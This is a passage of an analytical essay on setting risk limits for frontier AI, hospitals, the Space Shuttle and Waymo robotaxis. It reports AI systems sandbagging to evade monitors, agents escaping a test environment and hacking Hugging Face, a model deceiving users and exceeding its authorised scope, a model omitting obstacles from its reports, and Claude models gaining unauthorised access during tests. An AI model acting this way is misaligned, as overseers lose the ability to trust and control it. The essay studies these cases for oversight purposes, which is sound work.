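| Required safeguards | Adds protections to match the level | Training against jailbreaks, monitoring whenever the model uses tools, stricter isolation inside the company |
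| Safeguard review | Checks whether the protections work | Jailbreak attempts by staff and outsiders; a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks |
| Decision | Releases, restricts or withholds the model | Broad release |

Testers sometimes switch off a model's usual safeguards for the capability test to learn what an attacker could do after getting past them. An unclear result can also trigger restrictions. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, and it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). This puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the model is below the threshold, which is sensible because tests can miss an ability. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on purpose without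 the monitors noticing.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, now in its third version, relies more on argument than on fixed triggers. The company publishes a risk report on threats, evidence and safeguards every three to six months. Its chief executive, its board and the trust that elects most of the board can each veto large advances in capability. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. The third version dropped Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risk. In a reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

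Developers can also rewrite their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A revision can make a threshold more accurate, but the company also benefits from raising it.

### Limits that developers imposed in 2026

| Model and date | Limit | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, February to June | Selected partners only | It could find exploitable flaws in almost any software, and stronger safeguards weren't ready |
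| Anthropic's Model 2, August | Internal use only | None beyond having no plans to release it |
| OpenAI's Astra models, August | Internal work paused until it met stricter security rules | Possible Critical cyber capability |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Release cancelled | Deception and exceeding its authorised tasks |
| Claude 5.2, November | Cyber and biology help restricted in the public version | Risk of misuse in those two fields |

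Anthropic gave Mythos to cybersecurity companies through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, this was the first time since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that a developer had initially withheld a model from the public entirely. Amodei says that Anthropic first had models of this class in February and made them generally available in June, once it had better cyber safeguards. He says the delay let many companies secure their systems and probably erased much of Anthropic's lead of several months.

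Anthropic has kept two tiers of access. Its public model, Fable 5.2, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, but Mythos has looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity, as thezvi explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI similarly trained a single model, Astra, to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

OpenAI's August pause was partly a reaction to a July incident in which its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI then stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring. Astra was not involved in the incident, Seetharaman reported for Reuters, but the new rules applied to it as well. OpenAI restarted a large training run for future Astra models on 28 August but kept many other workloads paused until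 it could move them to more secure systems. The same month, Anthropic insisted that its safeguards were good enough to continue without slowing down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Because OpenAI's pause followed an incident, the Astra case can't show how strictly OpenAI would have applied its framework if nothing had gone wrong.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, a decision based on tests alone. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception. The model also went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it told users about the work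 it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

OpenAI's decision to withhold the successor to GPT-6 Astra is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a release because of a safety assessment, even at a commercial cost. It is weaker evidence for capability thresholds, because OpenAI based the decision on how the model behaved. Less than four weeks earlier, the company had released Astra with Critical cyber capabilities, and a limit based only on capability would have treated the two models alike.

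It's also hard for outsiders to tell what safety standard OpenAI required for release. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out that the original newspaper report didn't name the two safety evaluations on which GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Poor reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI had cancelled the GPT-6.1 launch. OpenAI may well have had good reasons for treating the two models differently, since a model that omits an obstacle isn't necessarily as deceptive as one that misstates what it did.

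### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report covered its models up to 15 July 2026. It claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings was low. (Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.) In February Anthropic had called this risk "very low". The argument for the new rating has eight parts:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed.
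2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should cause little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and that Anthropic has missed, should cause little harm.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
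6. They are somewhat likely to prevent one from unknown misalignment that affects everything.
7. Anthropic has considered enough threats.
8. The risk that someone deliberately builds a misaligned model is low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had access to Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains material missing from the public one, but not to the company's models or other records. They call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check.

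METR's best guess was also that the risk was low. Its main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, which is closest to the first of Anthropic's eight claims. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples in the internal version also led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

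So METR agreed with the conclusion while doubting much of the argument for it. Similarly, an engineer might agree that a shuttle with bad brakes is safe because its motor can't exceed walking pace. METR's agreement is useful, but it wouldn't support the same conclusion about a more capable model.

In May METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on another part of Anthropic's previous report, which claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of a small sample of staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

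### Why a limit based on weak capability must expire

A limit that relies on a model being too weak to do harm will lapse once models become strong enough. Suppose that a developer measures ability on some scale, that its best model scores $c$, that danger begins at $T$ and that scores rise by $g$ a month. The justification lasts for

$$t = \frac{T-c}{g}$$

months. Take an invented margin of 12 points and growth of one point a month, which gives a year. If growth then speeds up to 1.9 points a month, the margin lasts only 6.3 months.

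That acceleration is METR's estimate for Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Over that range, the hypothetical 12-month margin would last between 4.3 and 8 months. A risk report issued every six months could therefore arrive after the limit was no longer justified.

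Outside review adds to the delay. METR published its misalignment review 97 days after the report's cut-off date. By then Anthropic had newer internal models, having finished training Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. METR's agreement therefore did not cover the strongest models Anthropic was using when the review came out.

A developer can deal with this by writing an expiry condition into the limit, as the invented bank did for its agent. The bank's limits expire when the model, tools or instructions change, but a limit based on weak capability should also expire on a fixed date or when a new model passes a stated score. A person would then have to approve the model's actions until the developer had made a new safety case. The score is needed because ability can jump before the date, and Anthropic's risk report lists sudden changes with scale among its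 limitations. The limit should still have a date because scores may be unreliable if models have learned to recognise tests.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts that evidence about one generation of models may not be enough for the next. It also explains that tests can become outdated, since a newer model may spot artificial details that an older one missed. As a result, tests can overstate or understate how well a model behaves in real use. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

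Even with an expiry condition, people have to agree on when the threshold has been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already passed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR says she thinks Anthropic has since passed its threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger its policy on automated research. The measurement had been made, but people still disagreed about what the threshold's wording meant.

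Outsiders can't settle the dispute from the published evidence. Anthropic gave METR far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) than the misalignment reviewers had, but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable aim, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's reading.

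### What the law requires before release

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Each company must publish a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. By the time it releases a model, the company must also publish the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on use, a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and the role outside evaluators played.

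The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It doesn't specify how likely a risk must be to qualify as "material", what level of ability counts as dangerous or which safeguards are enough. Companies don't need permission to release a model, but they must follow their own frameworks or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company can therefore reduce its risk of penalties by promising less in its framework.

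Anthropic has a separate "frontier compliance framework" for this purpose. Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was replying to, calls it weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and says it contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defends the framework, too, on grounds of flexibility.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Developers that sign the chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They define risk tiers by measurable capabilities, add a safety margin, and must not put the model on the market if they judge the risk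 unacceptable.

They also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time of release. In it, they must explain why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. SB 53 doesn't require an equivalent list. Under the code, developers choose where the tiers begin, how wide the margin should be and how much risk to accept, so two signatories could test equally capable models and reach opposite decisions.

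### A common yardstick

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a way to make such decisions comparable. Developers would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

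$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\Bigr)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the word (or piece of a word) that came next, and $N$ is the number of predictions. If a model gave the right words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure takes little compute, works for any language model whose probabilities are available, and doesn't require anyone to test dangerous skills.

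Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected its use to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. A model can become much better at breaking into computers this way without getting better at predicting text, so it could stay within a perplexity limit while crossing a cyber threshold. This seems a decisive objection to basing release decisions on perplexity alone. Perplexity might still help to pace the early stage of training, in which models learn mainly by predicting text.

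### Whether access tiers bring context back

Ability tests don't measure how people will use a model, and perplexity is an extreme case of this problem. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic has recommended that safety evaluations measure whether a model's answers make harm more or less likely, and not just what the model can do. In one of its examples, a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals but would fail a user who needed help.

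Supporters of capability limits reply that access tiers restore some context about who is using a model. An explanation of how to exploit a software flaw helps a company repair its own servers, but it is dangerous if a thief gets it. A developer that checks who is asking can therefore restrict such explanations without listing every legitimate use.

An invented example shows how much this can achieve. Suppose that 10 million people use a public model and one in 100,000 of them wants to carry out a serious cyberattack. With no restrictions, that gives 100 attackers. The developer now blocks dangerous requests in the public version, and only 5% of attackers get past the block. It also opens an unrestricted tier for approved users. Ten thousand people apply, and one in 1,000 is an attacker, a higher share because attackers have more reason to apply. Vetting rejects 90% of those. The number of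 attackers who get dangerous help is

$$A = 10^{7} \times 10^{-5} \times 0.05 + 10^{4} \times 10^{-3} \times 0.1 = 5 + 1 = 6$$

The tiers cut the number from 100 to 6. Five of the six still use the public version, so better protection against jailbreaks would help more than stricter vetting. The calculation leaves out stolen accounts and the honest defenders whom the vetting turns away.

This is a good reply for deliberate misuse, where the main question is who the user is, but it doesn't work for ordinary mistakes. If the bank builds its chatbot on a public model, the access tier won't determine whether the chatbot may discuss loans or how large a refund it may pay, so the bank still has to define that operating domain itself. Almost every mistake the chatbot could make, such as a wrong answer about a mortgage, is also far less severe than the harms that frontier frameworks cover.

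Access tiers also do little about the risk from misaligned models inside the company. Anthropic's risk report treats a catastrophe from outside use as less likely than one from internal use, yet staff often have the strongest models and the fewest restrictions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. They ran without the released versions' cyber safeguards, as is usual in such tests. No customer was involved, so stricter access tiers would not have prevented these incidents.

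A developer can also create an access tier by accident. Anthropic's bioweapons filters did not run on 133 million contractor chats from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody had assessed those contractors for unrestricted access.

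## How well hazard assessments made in advance have predicted incidents

People who would set limits in advance and people who would learn them from operation disagree first about how often someone who studies a system beforehand names what goes wrong with it. Researchers can test this by taking a hazard assessment that assessors made without using the incident reports, collecting incidents from a separate record, and counting how many were of a kind the assessors had named. If the assessors also estimated likelihoods, researchers can compare those with how often each failure happened.

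The share of named hazards that later occurred as incidents is less useful than the share of incidents that were named in advance, because a hazard may never occur if staff guard against it. But vague wording can inflate the share of incidents counted as named in advance. A hazard described as "the car hits something" would match nearly every crash, but nobody could use it to set a limit.

Hospitals suit this kind of test because many of them keep incident databases and also analyse hazards by a standard method.

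### Failure mode and effects analysis

Aerospace and car engineers were using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) before hospitals took it up in the 1990s. A team of people who know the work maps it step by step and lists the ways each step could fail, which are the failure modes. The team scores each one from 1 to 10 for severity ($S$), likelihood of occurrence ($O$) and difficulty of detection ($D$), then multiplies the scores into a risk priority number:

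$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

The failures with the highest numbers get attention first.

Multiplying the scores is hard to defend because they are only rankings. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Scores of 3, 8 and 8 multiply to 192, and so do 8, 3 and 8. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) points out that if severity, the first score, rises by one point in each case, the totals become 256 and 216.

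The ranking can also be badly wrong. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021), treating the wrong patient at a UK cancer centre scored 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 and ranked 31st of 36 failure modes. Placing the right patient less than 5 mm out of position scored 4 × 9 × 7 = 252 and ranked fourth. Gilmore and Rowbottom recommend listing the three scores side by side with severity first, which moves treating the wrong patient close to the top.

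### Four tests in hospitals

In 2009 two teams at teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust analysed what could go wrong when staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Shebl and colleagues then checked three years of incident reports on the same drugs. Of the 22 reports within the scope of the analysis, 13 described a kind of failure that the teams had named. Of the other nine, seven described omitted doses, the most common failure in the incident reports, and two described prescriptions for the wrong route into the body.

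At the cancer centre, a team of seven listed 36 failure modes for lung radiotherapy in about 30 hours of staff time. Over two years, the centre had treated 750 patients with this therapy, and staff had reported 38 incidents. The team's list didn't cover 13 of them: six delays, three problems with appointment times, two missed scans, one failure to tell a patient about a change in treatment, and one technical fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable.

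Yang, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data*, ran the same test on treatment planning for another form of radiotherapy. Their team listed 63 failure modes, but the list left out 13 of 33 near misses. In the fourth study, at a university hospital in Erlangen, Germany, the incidents came after the assessment. Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, report that the original list covered five of six adverse events and 17 of 31 relevant near misses.

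| Study | Incidents compared | Of a kind the team had named | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | 22 | 13 (59%) | 39–77% |
| Yang and colleagues | 33 | 20 (61%) | 44–75% |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | 38 | 25 (66%) | 50–79% |
| Kornek and colleagues | 37 | 22 (59%) | 43–74% |

Together, the teams had named the kind of failure in 80 of 130 incidents, or 62%. The four results are closer to each other than samples this small would normally produce, so the agreement is partly luck. Yang's team identified 20 of its 33 near misses and missed 13. Kornek and colleagues mistakenly give 13 as the number identified, which makes the two results look less alike than they are. The antibiotic incidents happened before the assessment, so some team members may have remembered them, which would inflate the score.

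The share of incidents predicted also depends on whether researchers count reports or kinds of failure. At Erlangen, 133 reports of all severities were relevant to the assessment, and 91 of them (68%) matched a failure on the team's original list. But 68 of those 91 concerned the same kind of failure, in which someone left out, mislabelled or wrongly outlined a healthy organ on the treatment plan. The reports matched 11 kinds of failure on the list and led analysts to identify 16 others, so the team had foreseen only 41% of the 27 kinds.

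### What the teams missed

Many of the incidents that the assessment failed to predict involved something done late or not at all, such as an omitted dose or a missed scan. Gilmore and Rowbottom say their team mostly discussed wrong actions. They also suspect that scoring each failure drew attention towards measurable physical harm and away from delays and poor communication, which upset patients without changing the outcome of treatment. They suggest asking, at every step of the map, what ensures that the step happens.

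That question would also help people who write limits for software. Most limits restrict what a system does, so a system can fail by omission without breaking them. If the invented bank's agent never blocks a customer's stolen card, it still stays within its limits on refunds, tools and hours.

It's less clear whether teams tend to miss only minor problems. None of the 38 lung incidents harmed a patient. In Yang and colleagues' final paper, the 13 missed events were significantly less severe than the failures the team had named. But *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* (2014), an earlier conference abstract on the same work, reports that the hospital's own system had rated three of the 13 as severe or critical. Kornek and colleagues found no difference in risk between the failures their team had named and those it had missed, but they had already excluded reports with negligible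 effects.

Incident reports were less complete than the assessments. Yang and colleagues counted 76 possible failures across the two sources, 43 of which appeared only in the FMEA. At Erlangen, staff never reported 12 of the 23 failures on the original list. Some of those 12 may be rare and others well guarded against, but a hospital that waited for incidents would have had no warning of them.

### How well the teams judged likelihood

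The antibiotic teams' estimates of likelihood had little relation to the incident record. They expected most of the failures to recur at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams expected one of the failures to occur every three or four days, but the staff who reported it called it rare.

The incident reports may be less accurate than the teams' estimates. Shebl and colleagues cite a study in which a hospital's reporting system picked up only about 6% of the adverse events that researchers found by reading patients' notes. If that rate applied here, the 22 reports over three years would represent about 370 incidents, or ten a month, and the teams' estimates would look reasonable. Researchers therefore can't judge the estimates by comparing them with reported frequencies unless they know how many incidents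 go unreported.

Under-reporting is less of a problem when testing whether a team named the right kinds of failure, provided that staff report every kind about equally. They probably don't, since physicists and radiographers filed all 38 lung reports and doctors filed none directly.

### Two groups, one clinic

Another way to judge a list of hazards is to have a second group write one independently. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) did this in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, at a London service that monitors patients on the blood thinner warfarin. Five people spent two hours on a structured brainstorm, asking "what if" at each step, and named 61 risks. Five others with matching jobs spent six hours on a hospital version of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and named 72. The groups had the same facilitators and the same map of the service, but fewer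 than half of the risks on either list had even a partial match on the other. The FMEA group marked 12 risks as both top-rated and in need of further analysis, and none of these had a full match on the brainstorming group's list.

The overlap gives a rough idea of how many risks both groups missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way: they tag one catch, release it, and see how many tagged fish turn up in the next. If the lists have $n_1$ and $n_2$ risks and share $m$, the estimated total is

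$$N \approx \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1$$

Potts and colleagues counted a partial match as half a match, which makes $m$ about 23 and $N$ about 190. The two lists together contained about 110 different risks, so about 80 were on neither.

The true number is probably higher. The formula assumes that the groups searched independently, but both used the same map, which covered only what the service itself controlled. Both lists largely omitted the serious problems that earlier incident investigations had found in communication with other services, particularly patients' GPs. The FMEA group asked whether patients understood their treatment, but set the question aside because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise. Analysts who work through a written operating domain entry by entry could miss hazards in the same way.

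This comparison doesn't require incident data, which makes it attractive for AI. Two teams could each list a software agent's hazards before release, then compare their lists to estimate how incomplete they are.

The hospital results may not carry over to AI. People run most of the processes studied, and the assessment teams included staff who already knew the work. Assessors of a new kind of agent would lack that experience, so they might well predict fewer than three in five of its later incidents. They might do better on a narrow system with few hand-overs between people, but none of these studies tested one.

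### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle flew often enough to test estimates of how likely a catastrophe was. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

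NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Its engineers estimated the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, which implies a 39% chance of two or more losses over that many flights. Managers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100,000, which makes the chance about one in a million. The engineers' estimate therefore fits the record well, while the managers' is untenable.

Even 1 in 100 seems to have been too optimistic for the early flights. NASA's *Shuttle Risk Progression* later used 30 years of experience to reconstruct how the risk had changed. The news site collectSPACE reports the results as a risk of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with Challenger's last flight. These figures come from a model, not a count of losses. If they are right, NASA had a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before that one without a disaster.

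Those 24 flights couldn't have shown whether the engineers or the managers were right. By the $3/n$ rule, they excluded only a risk above about 1 in 8 per flight, so both estimates were compatible with the operating record until the accident.

### Estimates of catastrophic AI risk

Waymo can compare its forecasts with its fleet's record, but nobody can yet check forecasts of catastrophic AI risk in this way. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts and compares two methods of quantifying that risk. Each method's developers include some of the paper's authors.

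The first method starts from particular scenarios, such as a type of cyberattack. Analysts divide the attack into steps and use past data to estimate how often it happens without AI and how much damage it does. Experts then estimate a range for how much a model with given test scores would improve an attacker's chances at each step. A computer samples many combinations of values from these ranges to produce a range for the expected annual damage.

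The second uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each combination of causes. Its variables can include the model's abilities and the strength of the defences. It estimates the probability that a threat crosses a level at which someone should act, for instance by pausing a deployment. Standard networks can't contain loops, so they don't represent well how attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. The number of probabilities experts must supply can also grow exponentially as the network gets more complex.

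Small changes in a risk model's assumptions can greatly change its estimate. Suppose an attack has five steps and the attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. If the steps are independent, about 3% of attacks succeed ($0.5^5$). If the attacker's AI model is either good at all five or bad at all five, 50% succeed. Most current risk models assume independence. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, since an AI model that helps write malware will probably also help the malware escape detection.

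Flood forecasters can check their models against flood records, but the AI catastrophes in question haven't happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Waiting for a catastrophe to get that evidence would defeat the purpose of assessing risks in advance. Even in cybersecurity, where the data are better, the usual databases of software flaws don't record whether AI played a part. As more attackers use AI, it will also become harder to measure what they could have done without it.

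Jackson and colleagues suggest some partial checks. Analysts can vary the inputs to see whether the result changes much, but a wrong estimate, such as the 1 in 100,000 from NASA's managers, could pass this test. An experiment can test one part of a risk model more directly. For example, researchers could give novice hackers access to an AI model, measure how much better they do at a task, and compare that with the improvement assumed in the risk model.

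Analysts can model only some of the possible scenarios, so many estimates are probably lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound can be useful for deciding which safeguard to build first, but showing that a deployment is safe enough requires an upper bound.

### Learning from other products' incidents

Less severe AI failures leave a record that developers can search for warnings. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that suggests past incidents that might be relevant to a new product. The tool draws on 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products, and scores each pairing by shared features, such as the technology and field of use, and by how similar the descriptions are. For a digital wallet, it suggested a case in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations and account information. A wallet and a chatbot do different jobs, but both hold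 customer data that other customers shouldn't see.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the tool's suggested incidents as more relevant than those from a simpler text comparison in 86.2% of 246 cases. On products collected over the following 20 months, the figure was 85.3%. These results don't show whether the tool can predict incidents, because GPT-4o judged only relevance and nobody checked whether anything similar later happened to the products. GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores used to train the tool. A human rater agreed with GPT-4o on 43 of 50 sampled pairs, which gives some support to its relevance judgments.

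Tang and colleagues could use their data to test whether the tool predicts incidents. They could compare its suggestions for products listed by October 2024 with later incidents involving those products, though incidents involving small products probably seldom reach a database. Past incidents may also be a poor guide to new kinds of system, such as autonomous agents, which made up 1% of the products in the first collection and 18% of those added later.

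### Feeding incidents back into the assessment

Hospitals have combined hazard analysis with incident reports for some time. *Incident Learning and Failure-Mode-and-Effects-Analysis Guided Safety Initiatives in Radiation Medicine* (Kapur, Goode and colleagues, 2013) describes six safety measures in the authors' department that were guided by both. At Erlangen, Kornek and colleagues linked incident reporting directly to the hazard analysis. When staff reported a problem, a screen showed the failures already listed in the analysis for that step. Staff selected the matching failure or opened a new issue, and analysts traced new issues back to failures the team had overlooked.

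The hospital's list of possible failures grew from 23 to 39 in 15 months. One addition was that an experimental AI model might outline a bleed as a tumour. The hospital could add such a failure after a single near miss.

The estimates of likelihood improved much more slowly. Kornek and colleagues used a statistical test that checks, as reports accumulate, whether there is enough evidence to raise a rating. After ten months, they raised one rating from "several times a year" to "at least once a month", for the healthy-organ failure that staff reported 68 times. No other failure had enough reports to change its rating. The researchers never lowered a rating, because a lack of reports might mean only that staff weren't reporting.

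### Whether naming the condition is enough

Supporters of setting limits in advance can reply that doing so doesn't require accurate probabilities. An engineer who knows that fog is dangerous can decide to keep a car out of it without knowing how often it causes crashes. This is a good reply when the operator can detect the condition and avoid it easily. A hospital should check each patient's identity before treatment whether mix-ups would otherwise happen once a year or once a decade. For limits like these, the antibiotic teams' poor match on frequency hardly matters.

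The reply doesn't help with conditions that nobody named in advance, which account for about two in five of the incidents in the hospital tests. A cap on consequences, such as the hypothetical bank's daily refund limit, can cover some of them, but a cap on the dose a nurse may give doesn't prevent a missed dose.

An operator cannot exclude a hazard that is part of the job. A doctor might outline a tumour wrongly on any patient, and a chatbot might give a wrong answer in any conversation. The operator has to decide how much checking to do, based on how often errors occur and how many the checks catch. The lung team originally scored only gross outlining errors, which gave a risk priority number of 120. When Gilmore and Rowbottom rescored the failure for subtler errors, which are less severe but more common and harder to spot, the number doubled to 240. They concluded that having a second doctor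 review the outline would significantly reduce the risk.

Long lists of risks cause a similar difficulty. The warfarin service may have had 190 or more risks, and it couldn't have avoided every condition on such a list and still treated patients. Its managers would have to choose which risks to deal with first, and to do that they would need at least a rough idea of how likely each one was.

People may also ignore an identified condition. Before Challenger's last flight, NASA knew that the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets, had a long history of erosion. Managers launched anyway, in record cold and with ice on the pad. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* concludes that some launch criteria should be impossible to waive. Without such a rule, the estimated probability of failure matters again, because a manager who puts the risk at 1 in 100,000 has much less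 reason to postpone a launch than one who puts it at 1 in 100.

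## What happened to robotaxi limits after incidents

Waymo repeatedly changed the limits on its robotaxis in 2026, often within a day of its cars driving somewhere they shouldn't have. Its freeway service is the most complete public test so far of a limit set in advance. Waymo reviews each release before launch, and the hazard was ordinary roadworks. The company also had to explain its recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, which publishes the filings.

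Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the company said its experience, "comprehensive testing" and operational preparation supported a safe service.

### What California had approved

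Waymo's official operating domain was very wide. Its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) reproduces the version that the California DMV approved on 21 November 2025. That version covers all road types, speed limits and hours of the day, and all rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road, but doesn't mention roadworks or floods.

Waymo may also adjust the operating parameters for some or all of its cars, for example around certain road features or in certain weather. Waymo therefore sets most of the limits that matter day to day, and it can tighten or relax them quickly. The approved domain alone gives little idea of where the cars actually go.

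A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a robotaxi company may charge passengers. On 14 August 2026, it approved paid Waymo service in a larger area that includes parts of San Diego and Sacramento. Waymo had started returning to freeways seven weeks earlier, after its first freeway recall. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, and cited the San Francisco power cut. The commission replied in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) that safe driving was the DMV's responsibility. The DMV had approved the larger area in November 2025, months before the freeway incidents that led to the recall.

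### Freeways in 2026

| Date | Cars entering closed freeway lanes or work zones | What happened to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six, in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven, in the Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day |
| June | None listed | Waymo installed new software and began reopening freeways on 25 June |
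| 1 October to 6 November | Eight | Waymo narrowed its operating scope on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three | California banned driverless freeway operation from 11 November; Waymo then paused it nationwide |

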